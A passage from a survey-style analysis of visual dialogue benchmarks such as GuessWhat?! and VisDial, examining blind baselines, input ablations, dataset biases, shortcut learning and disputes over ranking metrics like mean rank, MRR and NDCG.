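In principle the crop should be more useful, because it shows the object's colour, shape and pose as well as what it is. But the model has to extract all this from the output of VGG, whose weights stay fixed during training. Recognition from crops also produces many errors, whereas the category label is always correct. In *Imagining Grounded Conceptual Representations from Perceptual Information in Situated Guessing Games*, Suglia, Vergari and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to name GuessWhat?! objects from the output of a newer network, and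 it was right 65% of the time.

Among models that also know the object's position, the error is 26.2% with the crop and 21.5% with the category. This 4.7-point difference is the fairest estimate of how much imperfect recognition raises the error.

Adding pixels to the best model's input increases its error from 21.5% to 22.1% with the crop and to 23.5% with the whole photograph. Extra input can't raise the lowest possible error, so the increase must come from the way these models learn. With the crop, the training error falls while the test error rises, which is a sign that the model overfits to details of the training crops. With the photograph, both errors rise. De Vries and colleagues stopped training when the validation error stopped improving, so training may have ended before this model learned to use its other inputs well.

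Suglia and colleagues added a breakdown of the results by question type. Their overall figures for the original answerers match the published ones to the decimal, so they are not an independent replication. On colour questions, the model given the question, position and crop scored 67.25%. With the category in place of the crop, the score was 61.83%. With both, it was 59.14%, even though that model had all the information available to the other two. The category is enough to answer so many common questions that the model may not have learned to make much use of the crop.

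Adding the crop reduced the error once the question could influence how the network processed the image. In *Modulating early visual processing by language*, De Vries, Strub and colleagues (2017) replaced VGG with a newer network, ResNet-50. With its standard output, adding the crop to the question, category and position still increased the error, from 21.5% to 22.55%. They then used the question to adjust the network's internal settings at every stage, so that it could process a crop differently for a question about colour than for one about shape, and the error fell to 19.52%.

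With only the question and the crop, the same change lowered the error from 29.92% to 25.06%, slightly below the 25.7% that the original model reached with the true category. The crops already contained useful information, so when an extra input brings no gain, the cause may be the model rather than the input.

### What the true category reveals and hides

The category helps more than the crop on average, but that average combines large effects in opposite directions. *They Are Not All Alike* (Testoni, Greco and colleagues, 2020) compares three answerers on successful games. The first, the original best model, gets the question, category and position. The second gets the photograph and the crop instead of the category. The third uses LXMERT, a vision-language model pretrained on images and text, also without the category. The table gives their accuracy.

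| Question type | Category and position | Photograph, crop and position | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the target is | 93.4% | 83.2% | 91.1% |
| Location | 67.3% | 66.4% | 77.0% |
| Colour | 61.6% | 68.1% | 76.4% |
| Action | 64.3% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
| Size | 60.4% | 62.8% | 75.4% |
| All questions | 75.9% | 72.7% | 82.2% |

The category helps greatly with questions about what the target is, such as "Is it a vehicle?", and these are among the most common. It can't help much with "Is it the red one?", because a category such as "snowboard" doesn't specify a colour. The ranking of the inputs therefore depends partly on what players ask, and the crop could rank above the category overall if they asked about colour more often.

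LXMERT beat the original best score. It scored 6.3 points higher overall than the model given the true category, and only 2.3 points lower on questions about what the target is. Most of this lead comes from pretraining, since the same architecture scored 77.4% when trained from scratch. LXMERT's pretraining data included COCO, the source of the GuessWhat?! photographs, so some of the gain may come from pretraining on the same images.

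Suglia and colleagues call the boost from true categories "illusory", because models that always have these labels don't learn to use every kind of input. But the boost is a valid estimate of how much accuracy models lose through imperfect recognition. It is misleading only if someone reads the best model's 78.5% accuracy as a measure of visual understanding, since that model processes no pixels.

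Using true category labels also hides how a model handles unfamiliar objects, because it has no learned representation for a category outside its training data. Suglia and colleagues tested this on CompGuessWhat?!, an extension of the benchmark in which models play whole games. GDSE-CL, the best earlier model on ordinary games, won 59.8% of them but only 29.8% of games with categories outside COCO's, where random guessing would win 18.6%. When Suglia and colleagues replaced the category labels with representations computed from the crops, the model won 47.0% of these games.

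An oracle input is more informative when researchers first sort the errors it is supposed to fix. *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark for explaining chemistry, sorts errors on vision-language questions by cause, then adds expert-checked descriptions of chemical structures, relevant chemical knowledge, or both to the prompt. The descriptions corrected perception errors, and the knowledge filled gaps in what the models knew. But when a model had misjudged which feature was mainly responsible for an effect, supplying both raised the correction rate only from 14% to 19% in one case and from 12% to 16% in another, and neither change was statistically significant. A single overall error rate, like those for GuessWhat?!, can't separate these causes.

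### What the answerer misses without the conversation

GuessWhat?! is a dialogue benchmark, but its standard answerer receives one question at a time. Mazuecos and colleagues studied when this matters. In one of their examples, the target is the left one of two cars and is on the right of the photograph. After the players have established that the target is a car, the questioner asks, "Is it on the left?" The human answers "yes", but someone who sees only the photograph, the target and that question would say "no".

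They sampled 1,658 questions about properties such as location, colour and size, all asked after a "yes" had established what kind of object the target was. Two annotators agreed that the earlier dialogue changed the answer to 204 of these, or 12.3%. The share among all questions is probably lower, because questions like "Is it a car?" rarely depend on what came before.

On these 204 questions, the original best answerer scored 28.5%, and so did an answerer based on LXMERT, despite its much better overall accuracy. Scores below 50% are expected because the annotators selected questions for which ignoring the dialogue gives the wrong answer. The identical scores suggest that better vision doesn't solve the problem. Mazuecos and colleagues then used the earlier answers to work out which objects were still possible targets, and described the target's position relative to the region containing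 them. This raised the scores to 40.2% and 41.6%.

Giving a model the dialogue history can also introduce a shortcut. De Vries and colleagues noticed that short games start with roughly balanced answers but often end with "yes", while long games start with more "no" answers, which gradually become less common. People tend to stop asking once they have confirmed their guess. In *Artificial Intelligence Models Do Not Ground Negation, Humans Do*, Testoni, Greco and Bernardi (2022) counted 18,840 successful test games with at most ten questions, of which 16,366 (87%) end with a "yes".

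In successful games, a predictor that answers "yes" to the last question and "no" to all others would be wrong about 33% of the time, compared with 41.2% for the question-only model. It uses neither the question's text nor the image, only whether the question is the last one. The 33% is an estimate based on the answer shares from Mazuecos and colleagues and the average of 4.5 questions per successful game.

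In a live game, nobody knows that a question is the last one until the questioner stops. A test on recorded games can reveal this if the model is given the whole dialogue or its length. The original answerer receives neither, although a question's wording may hint at its position, since words like "person" and "food" are typical of first questions and "left" and "right" of later ones. Researchers who add dialogue history should end it at the current question and compare the model with a baseline that receives only the turn number.

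### The guesser

The guesser reads a finished dialogue and picks the target from the list of objects. It encodes the dialogue as one vector and each object's true category and position as another, then scores how well each object matches the dialogue. De Vries and colleagues tested it on human dialogues.

| Guesser | Test error |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 82.9% |
| Dialogue, with image features | 39.5% |
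| Dialogue, without image features | 38.7% |
| Human | 9.2% |

The best guesser doesn't use the photograph, but unlike a question-only baseline, it receives the categories and positions of all the objects, which amount to a short description of the scene. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the image features were too coarse to add to this description. Including them lowered the training error from 27.9% to 26.1% but raised the test error, which is again a sign of overfitting.

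Later guessers improved only gradually. *Guessing State Tracking for Visual Dialogue* (2020) lists two from earlier work with error rates of 36.2% and 35.8%. Testoni, Greco and Bernardi compared newer models on successful games. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, scored 67.9% without the photograph, and LXMERT scored 69.2% with it. Both models received the objects' true categories and positions, so the photograph still had little to add.

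Suglia and colleagues measured how much these labels matter. A guesser called GDSE scored 63.0% with true categories, 51.0% with categories predicted by their 65%-accurate classifier, and 46.0% with no categories. When they trained it to derive similar information from the crops, it scored 58.9%. Another guesser, ParallelAttention, lost only 3.7 points without categories, so some models depend on them more than others.

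The questions alone also give the guesser a shortcut. Testoni, Greco and Bernardi deleted every answer from the test dialogues, and the original type of guesser still scored 47.9%, down from 64.7% with the full dialogue. Random guessing scores about 17%, so the guesser kept nearly two thirds of its advantage over chance. Human questioners base each question on the previous answers, and their last question often describes the target. A guesser can therefore pick an object that matches the later questions without seeing the answers. Testoni, Greco and Bernardi did not retrain the models, so a guesser trained on questions alone might do better.

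The target is easier to find when the last answer is "yes". With only the last question and its answer, LXMERT found the target in 61.2% of the games that end with "yes" and 26.6% of those that end with "no". With the full dialogue, it found the target in 71.9% and 50.9% of these games, respectively. Since 87% of the games end with "yes", the overall accuracy mostly reflects performance on those games.

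People cope with "no" endings much better than models do. Testoni, Greco and Bernardi showed 300 of the games to new participants, with three people guessing in each. At least two of the three found the target in 86.7% of the games ending with "yes" and in 80.7% of those ending with "no". On the same games, the best models scored 71.3% and 50.7%. The gap between people and models is about 15 points for "yes" endings and 30 for "no" endings. Each group had only 150 games, so these figures are uncertain by several points.

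This experiment also suggests that human error on the guesser's task is probably higher than the 9.2% in the original table. That figure is close to the 9.0% of finished games that players lost, so it apparently describes people who had chosen the questions themselves. The new participants read other people's dialogues, as the guesser does. By the two-out-of-three standard, they failed in 16.3% of the games, all of which the original players had won.

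Testoni, Greco and Bernardi give the chance level as 12.5% for all games but 16.4% for each of the two groups. The 12.5% is one divided by eight, the average number of objects per game. The correct method is to calculate the chance of a correct random guess in each game, then average over games. If half the games had four objects and half had twelve, the average would be eight objects, but random guessing would succeed in 16.7% of games.

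### Comparing the two players

The guesser's 38.7% error can't be compared directly with the answerer's 21.5%. The answerer chooses among three replies, one of which is rare, and is scored on each question, while the guesser chooses among up to 20 objects and is scored on each game. Always answering "no" gives a 50.9% error, and picking an object at random gives 82.9%.

The answerer's error is 58% lower than its trivial baseline's and the guesser's is 53% lower, so the two improvements are much closer than the raw figures suggest. The answerer's error can't be compared with human error because de Vries and colleagues didn't measure how often a second person would give the same answers as the first.

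The answerer's errors also add up over a game. If it were wrong on 21.5% of questions independently, only 30% of five-question games would have no wrong answers. Real errors are not independent, because some targets are harder than others, but a guesser will still often get at least one wrong answer. *The Impact of Answers in Referential Visual Dialog* (Mazuecos, Blackburn and Benotti, 2021) gave human questions to different answerers and found that better answers directly improved the guesses.

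### When models play the whole game

De Vries and colleagues also trained a model to ask the questions. It asked five per game, the answerer model replied, and the guesser picked an object. The guesser's error rose from 38.7% with human dialogues to 53.2% with generated ones. This increase reflects poor questions, wrong answers and dialogues unlike those the guesser was trained on, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

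The question generator was trained on human answers but received the answerer model's replies during the test. To remove this mismatch, de Vries and colleagues trained another version on human questions paired with the model's replies. The error rose further, to 66.0%. A likely reason is that each human question followed from the true answer before it. For example, a player who asks whether the target is a person and hears "no" might then ask whether it is a car. If the model's wrong "yes" replaces that "no", the second question no longer makes sense.

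However, a questioner can learn to allow for the answerer's mistakes, so errors do not always accumulate. *Learning Goal-Oriented Visual Dialog Agents* (Chang and Peng, 2019) built an answerer with an error of 21.33%, almost the same as that of the original best model. One of the paper's questioners tracks the probability that each object is the target. It picks the question from a list of 200 whose answer should narrow down the target most, then updates the probabilities using its own model of how the answerer behaves.

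With eight questions, this questioner found the target in 81.8% of games when its model of the answerer was an exact copy. When the model was a separate network trained on human answers, it found the target in 71.2%. The human success rate in the comparison is 84.4%.

When the questioner has an exact copy of the answerer's model, the two can win even if the answers are wrong. For example, if the answerer always says "yes" when asked whether a bus is red, whatever its colour, the questioner's copy predicts that reply, and the questioner can treat a "yes" as evidence that the target is a bus. Chang and Peng's answerer uses only the question and the target's category and position, so a high success rate in such games doesn't show that either player can recognise what is in the photograph.

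## VisDial: models and people answering without the image

In VisDial, people answer in their own words, whereas the answerer in GuessWhat?! has three possible replies. The same photograph and question can therefore have many good answers in VisDial, and the benchmark needs a rule for which ones earn credit. Much of the disagreement among researchers over what VisDial's blind baselines prove was about this rule.

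### Questions from people who can't see the photograph

In *Visual Dialog*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016) paired crowd workers in a live chat about a COCO photograph. The questioner read a one-sentence caption but never saw the photograph, and asked questions to imagine the scene better. The answerer saw both. Each chat had ten questions and answers. Version 0.9 of the dataset has one chat for each of about 123,000 photographs, or 1.2 million questions. In a pilot, the questioner saw a very blurred copy of the photograph instead of a caption, which led to questions like "What is the pink patch at the bottom right?"

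Hiding the photograph from the questioner reduces visual priming bias. It also makes "no" a more common answer, because people who can't see a scene often ask about things that aren't there. In VisDial, 46.96% of yes/no answers are "yes", compared with 61.40% in VQA. Always giving the more common answer would therefore be wrong on 46.96% of these questions in VisDial and 38.60% in VQA.

These figures describe only the overall balance of yes/no answers. A particular question can still have a predictable answer, partly because the caption influences what people ask. One questioner who had read "An elephant walking away from a pool in an exhibit" asked "Is there only 1 elephant?", and the answer could be guessed from the caption. The caption is part of the dialogue history, so a model that gets the history but not the image still has a short description of the photograph.

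### One recorded answer among 100 candidates

Version 0.9 contains 337,527 different answers, with an average length of 2.9 words. Few models would reproduce the answerer's exact words, so Das and colleagues have them rank 100 candidate answers instead. One candidate is the answerer's actual reply. The others come from three sources:

- replies to the 50 most similar questions about other photographs
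- the 30 most popular answers in the dataset, such as "yes", "no", "2" and "white"
- replies to random questions, which fill the list up to 100 different answers

A model's score on a question depends only on the position, or rank, of the recorded answer in its ordering. The metrics summarise these ranks in different ways:

- Mean rank is the average rank, so lower is better.
- Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank, so higher is better.
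- Recall@k is the share of questions for which the recorded answer is among the top k.

A random ordering has an expected mean rank of 50.5, a mean reciprocal rank of 0.052 and a recall@1 of 1%.

Only the recorded answer counts as correct, even if other candidates mean the same thing. For example, the popular answers include both "grey" and "gray". If the answerer typed "grey", a model that ranks "gray" first fails on recall@1.

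### Scores with inputs removed

Das and colleagues trained versions of their models with and without the image and the history, and tested them on about 40,000 chats. The simplest encoder, late fusion, summarises each input separately and joins the summaries. The memory network stores each earlier question and answer as a separate entry and gives more weight to those that seem relevant to the current question.

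Each encoder feeds one of two decoders. A generative decoder learns to produce the recorded answer word by word, and ranks the candidates by the probability it assigns them. A discriminative decoder is trained on the lists of 100 candidates and learns to pick the recorded answer from each.

| Encoder and inputs | Reciprocal rank, discriminative | Mean rank, discriminative | Reciprocal rank, generative | Mean rank, generative |
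|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion: question | 0.5508 | 7.08 | 0.5048 | 17.89 |
| Late fusion: question, history | 0.5578 | 6.74 | 0.5055 | 17.78 |
| Late fusion: question, image | 0.5759 | 5.87 | 0.5204 | 16.84 |
| Late fusion: all three | 0.5807 | 5.78 | 0.5199 | 17.07 |
| Memory network: question, history | 0.5849 | 5.68 | 0.5115 | 17.74 |
| Memory network: all three | 0.5965 | 5.46 | 0.5259 | 17.06 |

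VisDial's equivalent of a dominant-class baseline is the answer prior, which ranks candidates by how common such answers are in the training data, without using the question. Its reciprocal rank is 0.3735. The discriminative question-only model scores 0.1773 higher and the best model scores 0.2230 higher, so the question and the candidates alone yield about 80% of the best model's improvement over the answer prior.

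The blind memory network, which gets only the question and the history, does better still. It reaches 95% of the best model's gain and beats the late fusion model that has all three inputs. Adding the image raises its recall@1 from 44.03% to 45.55%. With some 400,000 test questions, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small for a benchmark about images. This may be partly because the caption already describes the main contents of the photograph.

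The dialogue history adds little to the scores of the late fusion models, and with a generative decoder it slightly lowers the score of the model that has the image. The memory network uses the history better. As with the crops in GuessWhat?!, an input may add little because the model is weak rather than because the input is uninformative.

### How discriminative decoders exploit the candidate lists

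The discriminative question-only model scores 0.5508, higher than the 0.5259 of the best generative model given the question, image and conversation. Training on candidate lists therefore helped more than access to the image and conversation. Das and colleagues explain that discriminative models can adapt to biases in how the lists were put together, and say it is debatable whether exploiting these biases counts as progress.

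A simplified example shows how such a bias can work. Suppose "yes it is" is the recorded answer to 0.5% of questions. It is one of the 30 popular answers, so it appears in every list and is right in 0.5% of them. Suppose "two brown horses" is the recorded answer to one question in 100,000. It appears only when it is the recorded answer or one of the 69 or so fillers. If the fillers were random draws from all answers, it would be right in about one in 70 of the lists that contain it, or 1.4%.

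A model that uses only answer frequency would rank "yes it is" far above "two brown horses", because it is 500 times as common. A model trained on the lists can learn, without using the photograph or the question, that "two brown horses" is almost three times as likely as "yes it is" to be right when it appears. The exact odds vary because the filler answers in the real lists include answers to similar questions.

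The scores fit this explanation. Changing the question-only model's decoder from generative to discriminative raises recall@1 only from 39.78% to 41.24%, but recall@10 from 66.33% to 79.83%. Most of the improvement comes from recorded answers that the generative model had ranked below tenth place, where it would tend to place unusual answers. An assistant that composes its own answers gets no candidate list, so it could not use this shortcut.

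### People with and without the image

Das and colleagues also tested people, using an earlier release of the dataset (version 0.5). Ranking 100 answers would have been too tedious, so participants ranked only the recorded answer and the nine answers that a late fusion model with all three inputs had ranked highest. The study used 100 photographs with ten questions each, and three people did each task. The table also gives the results of two models on the same ten options.

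| Who answered | Inputs | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Question | 25.10% | 67.37% | 4.19 |
| People | Question, history | 30.31% | 70.53% | 3.91 |
| People | Question, image | 46.12% | 82.54% | 2.92 |
| People | All three | 48.03% | 83.76% | 2.83 |
| Memory network, discriminative | All three | 36.86% | 69.39% | 3.48 |
| Memory network, generative | All three | 32.16% | 61.94% | 4.47 |

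Seeing the image raised people's recall@1 by 21 points without the dialogue history and by 18 points with it. The history added 5 points without the image and 2 points with it. The image therefore helped people much more than the history did, and the two provided some of the same information.

These results can't be compared directly with the main table. Chance recall@1 is 10% with the ten options used here, but 1% with the 100 in the main test. The ten options are also harder to choose between, because a model had already filtered out less plausible candidates. Comparing the question-only model's 41.24% in the main test with the 25.10% for people who saw only the question would therefore wrongly suggest that models do better than people without the image.

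Even the gains from the image are not comparable between models and people. With 100 candidates, the question alone can rule out many answers, such as a colour in reply to "How many?" Few of these would be among a model's nine top-ranked answers, so the question would rule out fewer options there, leaving more for the image to contribute.

The results only partly support Das and colleagues' conclusion that people beat the best model even without seeing the image. People given the question and history lead by 1.1 points on recall@5, but a lead that small on 1,000 questions could easily be due to chance. On recall@1, the model leads them by 6.6 points, and it also has a better mean rank.

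People with full information still ranked the recorded answer first less than half the time. In the other cases they may still have been right about the photograph, because several options could be good answers. Some participants used the history to learn the answerer's style, which helped them choose among similar options. For example, someone who usually writes "yes it is" is more likely to have written that than "yes". This is also a shortcut, because it helps people identify the recorded wording without understanding the scene any better.

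### A model with neither vision nor dialogue

Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, tried a much simpler question-only model based on canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from 1936. They represent each word as a list of 300 numbers from an existing language tool, and average these lists to get one for each question and one for each answer. The method then looks for two matrices, W_Q and W_A, that make the following correlation as high as possible across the training pairs:

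corr(W_Qᵀx_Q, W_Aᵀx_A)

Here x_Q and x_A are the lists of numbers representing a question and its answer. The matrices map both into a shared space where questions lie close to the kinds of answers they usually get, such as questions about colour near colour words. The model ranks the candidate answers to a new question by how closely each one lines up with the question in this space. It has about 180,000 parameters, compared with about 20 million for the neural networks in the comparison, and trains in two seconds on an ordinary processor.

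The table compares it with other models on version 0.9. The last two rows show generative models that use all three inputs, one from the original VisDial paper and a later one called HCIAE-G-DIS.

| Model | Mean rank | Reciprocal rank | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer prior | 26.50 | 0.3735 | 23.55% | 53.23% |
| Correlation analysis, question only | 16.21 | 0.3031 | 16.77% | 58.06% |
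| Late fusion, question only | 17.89 | 0.5048 | 39.78% | 66.33% |
| Hierarchical encoder with attention | 16.79 | 0.5242 | 42.28% | 68.17% |
| HCIAE-G-DIS | 14.23 | 0.5467 | 44.35% | 71.55% |

Correlation analysis achieves a better mean rank than every generative model in the original paper and comes within two places of HCIAE-G-DIS. Massiceti and colleagues took this as evidence of biases in the data and flaws in the evaluation. They left out discriminative models, whose mean ranks are as low as 5.46, because they consider choosing from a list a poor substitute for answering.

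In *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"*, Das, Parikh and Batra (2019) accused the earlier paper of cherry-picking mean rank. Correlation analysis is far behind the neural models on all the other metrics. It falls below the answer prior on reciprocal rank and recall@1, although it beats the prior on recall@10. They added that the original VisDial paper had already reported question-only models that came close to the full ones, and that the comparison was unfair because correlation analysis used different word representations. They acknowledged that VisDial probably contains many biases that models can exploit.

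Massiceti and colleagues responded in an appendix to a revised version of their paper. They reran the method with other word representations, and its mean rank improved slightly to 15.86, so the result doesn't depend on an advantage from the original representations. They mainly argued that a low reciprocal rank doesn't show that a model answers badly, because the evaluation is wrong to treat only one answer as correct. For example, the recorded answer to "Does she have long hair?" is "No". Correlation analysis ranks that answer 41st, but its top choice is "No, it is short hair".

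### Why the metrics disagree

The invented ranks below show how two models can each look better, depending on the metric. Each model ranks the candidates for five questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the recorded answer | 1, 1, 1, 40, 57 | 4, 5, 5, 6, 30 |
| Mean rank | 20 | 10 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Recall@1 | 60% | 0% |
| Recall@5 | 60% | 60% |
| Recall@10 | 60% | 80% |

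Model A is often exactly right but sometimes far off, while Model B is usually close but never exactly right. Moving a recorded answer from rank 2 to rank 1 improves its reciprocal rank by 0.5, while moving it from 57 to 30 improves it by less than 0.02. In the mean rank, the first move counts as one place and the second as 27.

Like Model B, correlation analysis is good at finding the right kind of answer but has little basis for choosing among "no", "nope" and "no it is not". The answer prior always ranks the most common answers highest, so the recorded answer comes first quite often but ranks very low when it is unusual.

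Massiceti and colleagues showed that a good mean rank doesn't show that a generative model uses the photograph or the conversation. Das and colleagues found that correlation analysis is a weak model by the other metrics. But one blind model's weakness doesn't establish that good scores require the image, and the original paper had a stronger blind model. Its generative late fusion model scores 0.5048 with only the question and 0.5199 with the question, photograph and conversation. This comparison keeps the encoder and decoder the same, and it supports the concern about the data better than correlation analysis does.

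The argument about single correct answers is partly right, since people with full information also often fail to pick the recorded one. But a plausible answer may still be false. In another example, the question is "Are there people not on bus?" and the recorded answer is "Few". The three answers that correlation analysis ranks highest all mean that there are no people. Massiceti and colleagues present these as feasible alternatives, although they contradict what the person looking at the photograph wrote.

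They also used the model's scores to split each candidate list into a better and a worse group, and found the recorded answer in the better group for 87% of questions. They infer that the answers in that group are about equally good. The scores can't establish this, because they only measure how well an answer suits the question, not whether it is true of the photograph.

### Giving credit for several answers

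The two sides also disagreed about a new metric meant to solve the problem of multiple good answers. For version 1.0 of VisDial, annotators judged whether each of the 100 candidates was correct, for one question per photograph in parts of the dataset. An answer's relevance is the share of annotators who accepted it. The metric, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), starts from this sum:

ρ₁/log₂(2) + ρ₂/log₂(3) + … + ρ_K/log₂(K + 1)

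Here ρ₁ is the relevance of the answer that the model ranks first, ρ₂ that of the second, and so on. K is the number of candidates that at least one annotator accepted. Dividing the sum by its value for the best possible ordering gives a score between 0 and 1.

Massiceti and colleagues first said that this change had turned the task into classification and required models to see all the candidates in training. Das and colleagues replied that only the metric had changed, and that generative models could outperform discriminative ones on it. A memory network scored 0.5367 with a generative decoder and 0.4958 with a discriminative one. Massiceti and colleagues explained that only discriminative models had been on the public leaderboard when they wrote.

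Correlation analysis later scored 0.3504 on NDCG, compared with 0.5121 for a late fusion model with all three inputs. The method falls well short even though NDCG gives credit for several answers, so its poor results can't be due only to scoring against a single recorded answer.

### How many questions need the conversation?

The dispute was mostly about vision, but two later studies examined whether VisDial also tests the use of dialogue. Das and colleagues had noted that 98% of the chats and 38% of the questions contain a pronoun, and took this to confirm that a model must work out what words like "she" refer to. But a model may not need the dialogue history to interpret a pronoun if the photograph shows only one woman, or if the question is "Is it sunny?"

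Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *History for Visual Dialog*, showed crowd workers a photograph and a question without the earlier conversation. For 885 questions, at least two of three workers agreed on what they needed to answer. Of these, they could answer 67.12% confidently from the photograph and needed the earlier conversation for 10.96%. Most of the rest required common sense or a guess.

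Kim, Tan and Bansal (2020), in *Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue*, had two annotators review 1,000 questions along with the recorded answers. Both judged that the photograph was enough for 81.0% of the questions. The other 19.0%, including those on which the annotators disagreed, were counted as needing the dialogue history. The results are closer to those of Agarwal and colleagues than they first appear, because the photograph is enough for 86% of the questions in that study once those put down to common sense, guessing and similar categories are left out.

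Both shares could be too high. In the GuessWhat?! example with two cars, someone without the history would confidently give the wrong answer to "Is it on the left?" The workers in Agarwal and colleagues' study reported their own confidence, and they couldn't know about a misunderstanding that only the conversation would reveal. Kim and colleagues reduced this risk by showing the recorded answer, but that makes it easier to find an interpretation that fits.

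Kim and colleagues also checked 200 questions and found that the history alone was enough to answer only two. Yet the blind memory network ranked the recorded answer first for 44% of questions in the original test. Agarwal and colleagues found that "no" makes up 21% of all training answers and "yes" another 19%, so a model can often guess an answer that nobody could deduce from the text.

Agarwal and colleagues then adapted the model that had won the 2019 VQA Challenge and trained it on VisDial 1.0 with different inputs. The first two columns of scores below show results after ordinary training on the recorded answers. The last two show results after further training (fine-tuning) on 2,000 questions with relevance scores. All scores are out of 100.

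| Inputs | NDCG | Reciprocal rank | NDCG after fine-tuning | Reciprocal rank after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, history | 51.67 | 59.65 | 64.06 | 38.16 |
| Question, image | 59.94 | 59.67 | 70.82 | 37.34 |
| All three | 60.27 | 64.33 | 72.22 | 42.38 |

A model with the conversation but no photograph does as well on reciprocal rank as a model with the photograph but no conversation. Their NDCG scores differ by more than eight points. *VDialogUE* (2023), a later benchmark suite, describes VisDial as biased towards image content, so that models can ignore the conversation. The reciprocal ranks suggest that ignoring the photograph lowers a model's score by the same amount as ignoring the conversation.

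The conversation history does help on questions that people say require it. On the 97 questions the workers had marked this way, the model with only the question and image had a reciprocal rank of 55.55, while models that also had the history scored between 58.45 and 62.29. Their NDCG was also 1 to 3 points higher. These questions are too rare to affect the overall score much.

### Why more history can lower a score

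Kim and colleagues varied how much of the conversation their model received. With the full history, its reciprocal rank was 64.47 and its NDCG 57.81. With only the caption and the latest question and answer, the scores were 62.86 and 59.29. A model with no history scored 61.25 and 61.04. More history made the model better at finding the recorded answer but worse at ranking all the acceptable answers highly.

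Kim and colleagues suggest that models given a lot of dialogue history memorise keywords and patterns instead of learning to generalise. In one of their examples, an earlier answer about other people in the photograph mentions "3 persons". The model then picks an answer containing "3 persons" for a question about spectators, where the phrase refers to different people.

*Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (Qi, Niu and colleagues, 2019), by the winners of the 2019 Visual Dialog Challenge, reports similar patterns in existing VisDial models. The models favoured answers close to the average length of the earlier answers, and answers that repeated words from the conversation. They also tended to rank "yes" highly if it had occurred before, even when the correct answer was "no".

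Qi and colleagues argue that history should help a model understand the question, for example by showing what "it" means, but should not suggest an answer directly. They removed the direct connection from the history to the part of the model that picks the answer, and kept the one that helps interpret the question. NDCG rose by 3.1 to 4.7 points in the four models they tested, and from 57.21 to 61.88 in the simplest. The shortcuts became weaker but did not disappear, as matches between the top ten answers and object words from the history fell from about 5,200 to about 4,800.

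These patterns can explain why the two metrics move in opposite directions. The recorded answer comes from the same person as the earlier ones, so matching the length and wording of the earlier answers helps a model find it. The annotators whose ratings NDCG uses accept answers in any style, so matching that person's style doesn't help and may push other good answers down the ranking. Claims about how much a VisDial model relies on an input should therefore include the metric. Gat and colleagues, for example, measure reliance on each input separately for reciprocal rank and NDCG.

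VisDial models always receive a history of human answers, but a deployed assistant's history contains its own earlier answers. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tested five open vision-language models with and without the conversation history. With the history, one measure of hallucination rate rose by 11.7 percentage points, and the answers covered less of the image. The models tended to repeat and extend their earlier claims instead of describing anything new.

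### Safe answers and noisy labels

Fine-tuning on relevance scores is a shortcut to a higher NDCG. In Agarwal and colleagues' results, it raised the full model's NDCG from 60.27 to 72.22 but lowered its recall@1 from 51.12% to 26.94%. After fine-tuning, the blind model with history reached an NDCG of 64.06, which is higher than the full model's score before fine-tuning. Anyone who compared a fine-tuned model with one that wasn't fine-tuned could mistake this effect for better vision.

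Fine-tuned models learn to rank safe answers such as "I can't tell" higher, and annotators often accept these answers. On the 97 questions that need history, at least 13% of the full model's first choices were safe answers. The labels are also unreliable. Annotators gave the recorded answer a relevance score of zero for 21% of the fine-tuning questions and 9% of the validation questions. Agarwal and colleagues corrected these labels in the training data, which raised the full model's reciprocal rank from 42.38 to 46.92 and left its NDCG almost unchanged.

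Some researchers responded by combining models. *Ensemble of MRR and NDCG models for Visual Dialog* (2021) merges the rankings of one model that does well on reciprocal rank and another that does well on NDCG. The combined ranking keeps most of both scores, but it doesn't show which score better reflects the ability to answer questions about images.

### Scoring answers that models write themselves

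In *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* (2020), Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues proposed dropping the ranking task and instead having the model write an answer, which is compared with a set of acceptable answers. Some of their measures count shared words and phrases, while others compare numerical representations of meaning.

They support the change with an example in which one model ranks the recorded answer first five times and tenth five times, and another ranks it second all ten times. They say the first model scores better on reciprocal rank and on recall@1, recall@5 and recall@10, but this is true only of reciprocal rank (0.55 against 0.50) and recall@1. The second model does better on recall@5, by 100% to 50%, and the two tie on recall@10. The example still shows that the choice of metric can decide which model wins.

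For about 2,000 validation questions, the acceptable answers are those that at least one annotator accepted, plus the recorded one. The researchers estimated that annotating the whole dataset would have cost over $500,000, so they used correlation analysis to find candidates similar to the recorded answer. Of the answers this method selected, 62% were also in the human-approved sets, but it found only 33% of the answers in those sets. When crowd workers checked samples, they accepted 71% of the automatically selected answers and 81% of the human-approved ones.

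The new measures changed the order of the models. RvA, which uses the conversation to decide where to look in the image, had led the generative models on all the ranking metrics, but HCIAE-G-DIS beat it on most of the new measures. Scores also depended heavily on how a model composed its answers. Beam search, which develops several possible answers at once and keeps the most probable, raised the original paper's hierarchical model from 0.48 to 0.71 on METEOR, a measure of word overlap, with no change to the model's training or inputs.

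Correlation analysis scored 0.27 on METEOR, the lowest of any model, and was also last on most of the other measures, so its low reciprocal rank did reflect poor answers. But every neural model in the comparison had the photograph and the conversation. Without blind versions of the same models, we can't tell from the new scores whether the evaluation reduces the advantage of guessing from the question.

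Researchers continued to use the ranking task. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) tested the model FROMAGe on VisDial without training it on the dataset, and described its reciprocal rank of 0.220 as competitive. The answer prior had scored 0.3735 on version 0.9 without using the questions. FROMAGe had no chance to learn which answers VisDial's crowd workers tend to give, so its low score may reflect that as much as its ability to understand images.

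## Video dialogue, generated dialogue and navigation: one input removed at a time

In VisDial, a model given the question and the conversation but no photograph ranked answers almost as well as one given all three. In 2018 and 2019, researchers ran similar tests on dialogues about videos, computer-generated dialogues, and agents that move through simulated homes. These tasks have inputs that VisDial lacks, such as sound and the agent's earlier movements. The researchers usually trained a separate model for each combination of inputs.

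### Conversations about videos

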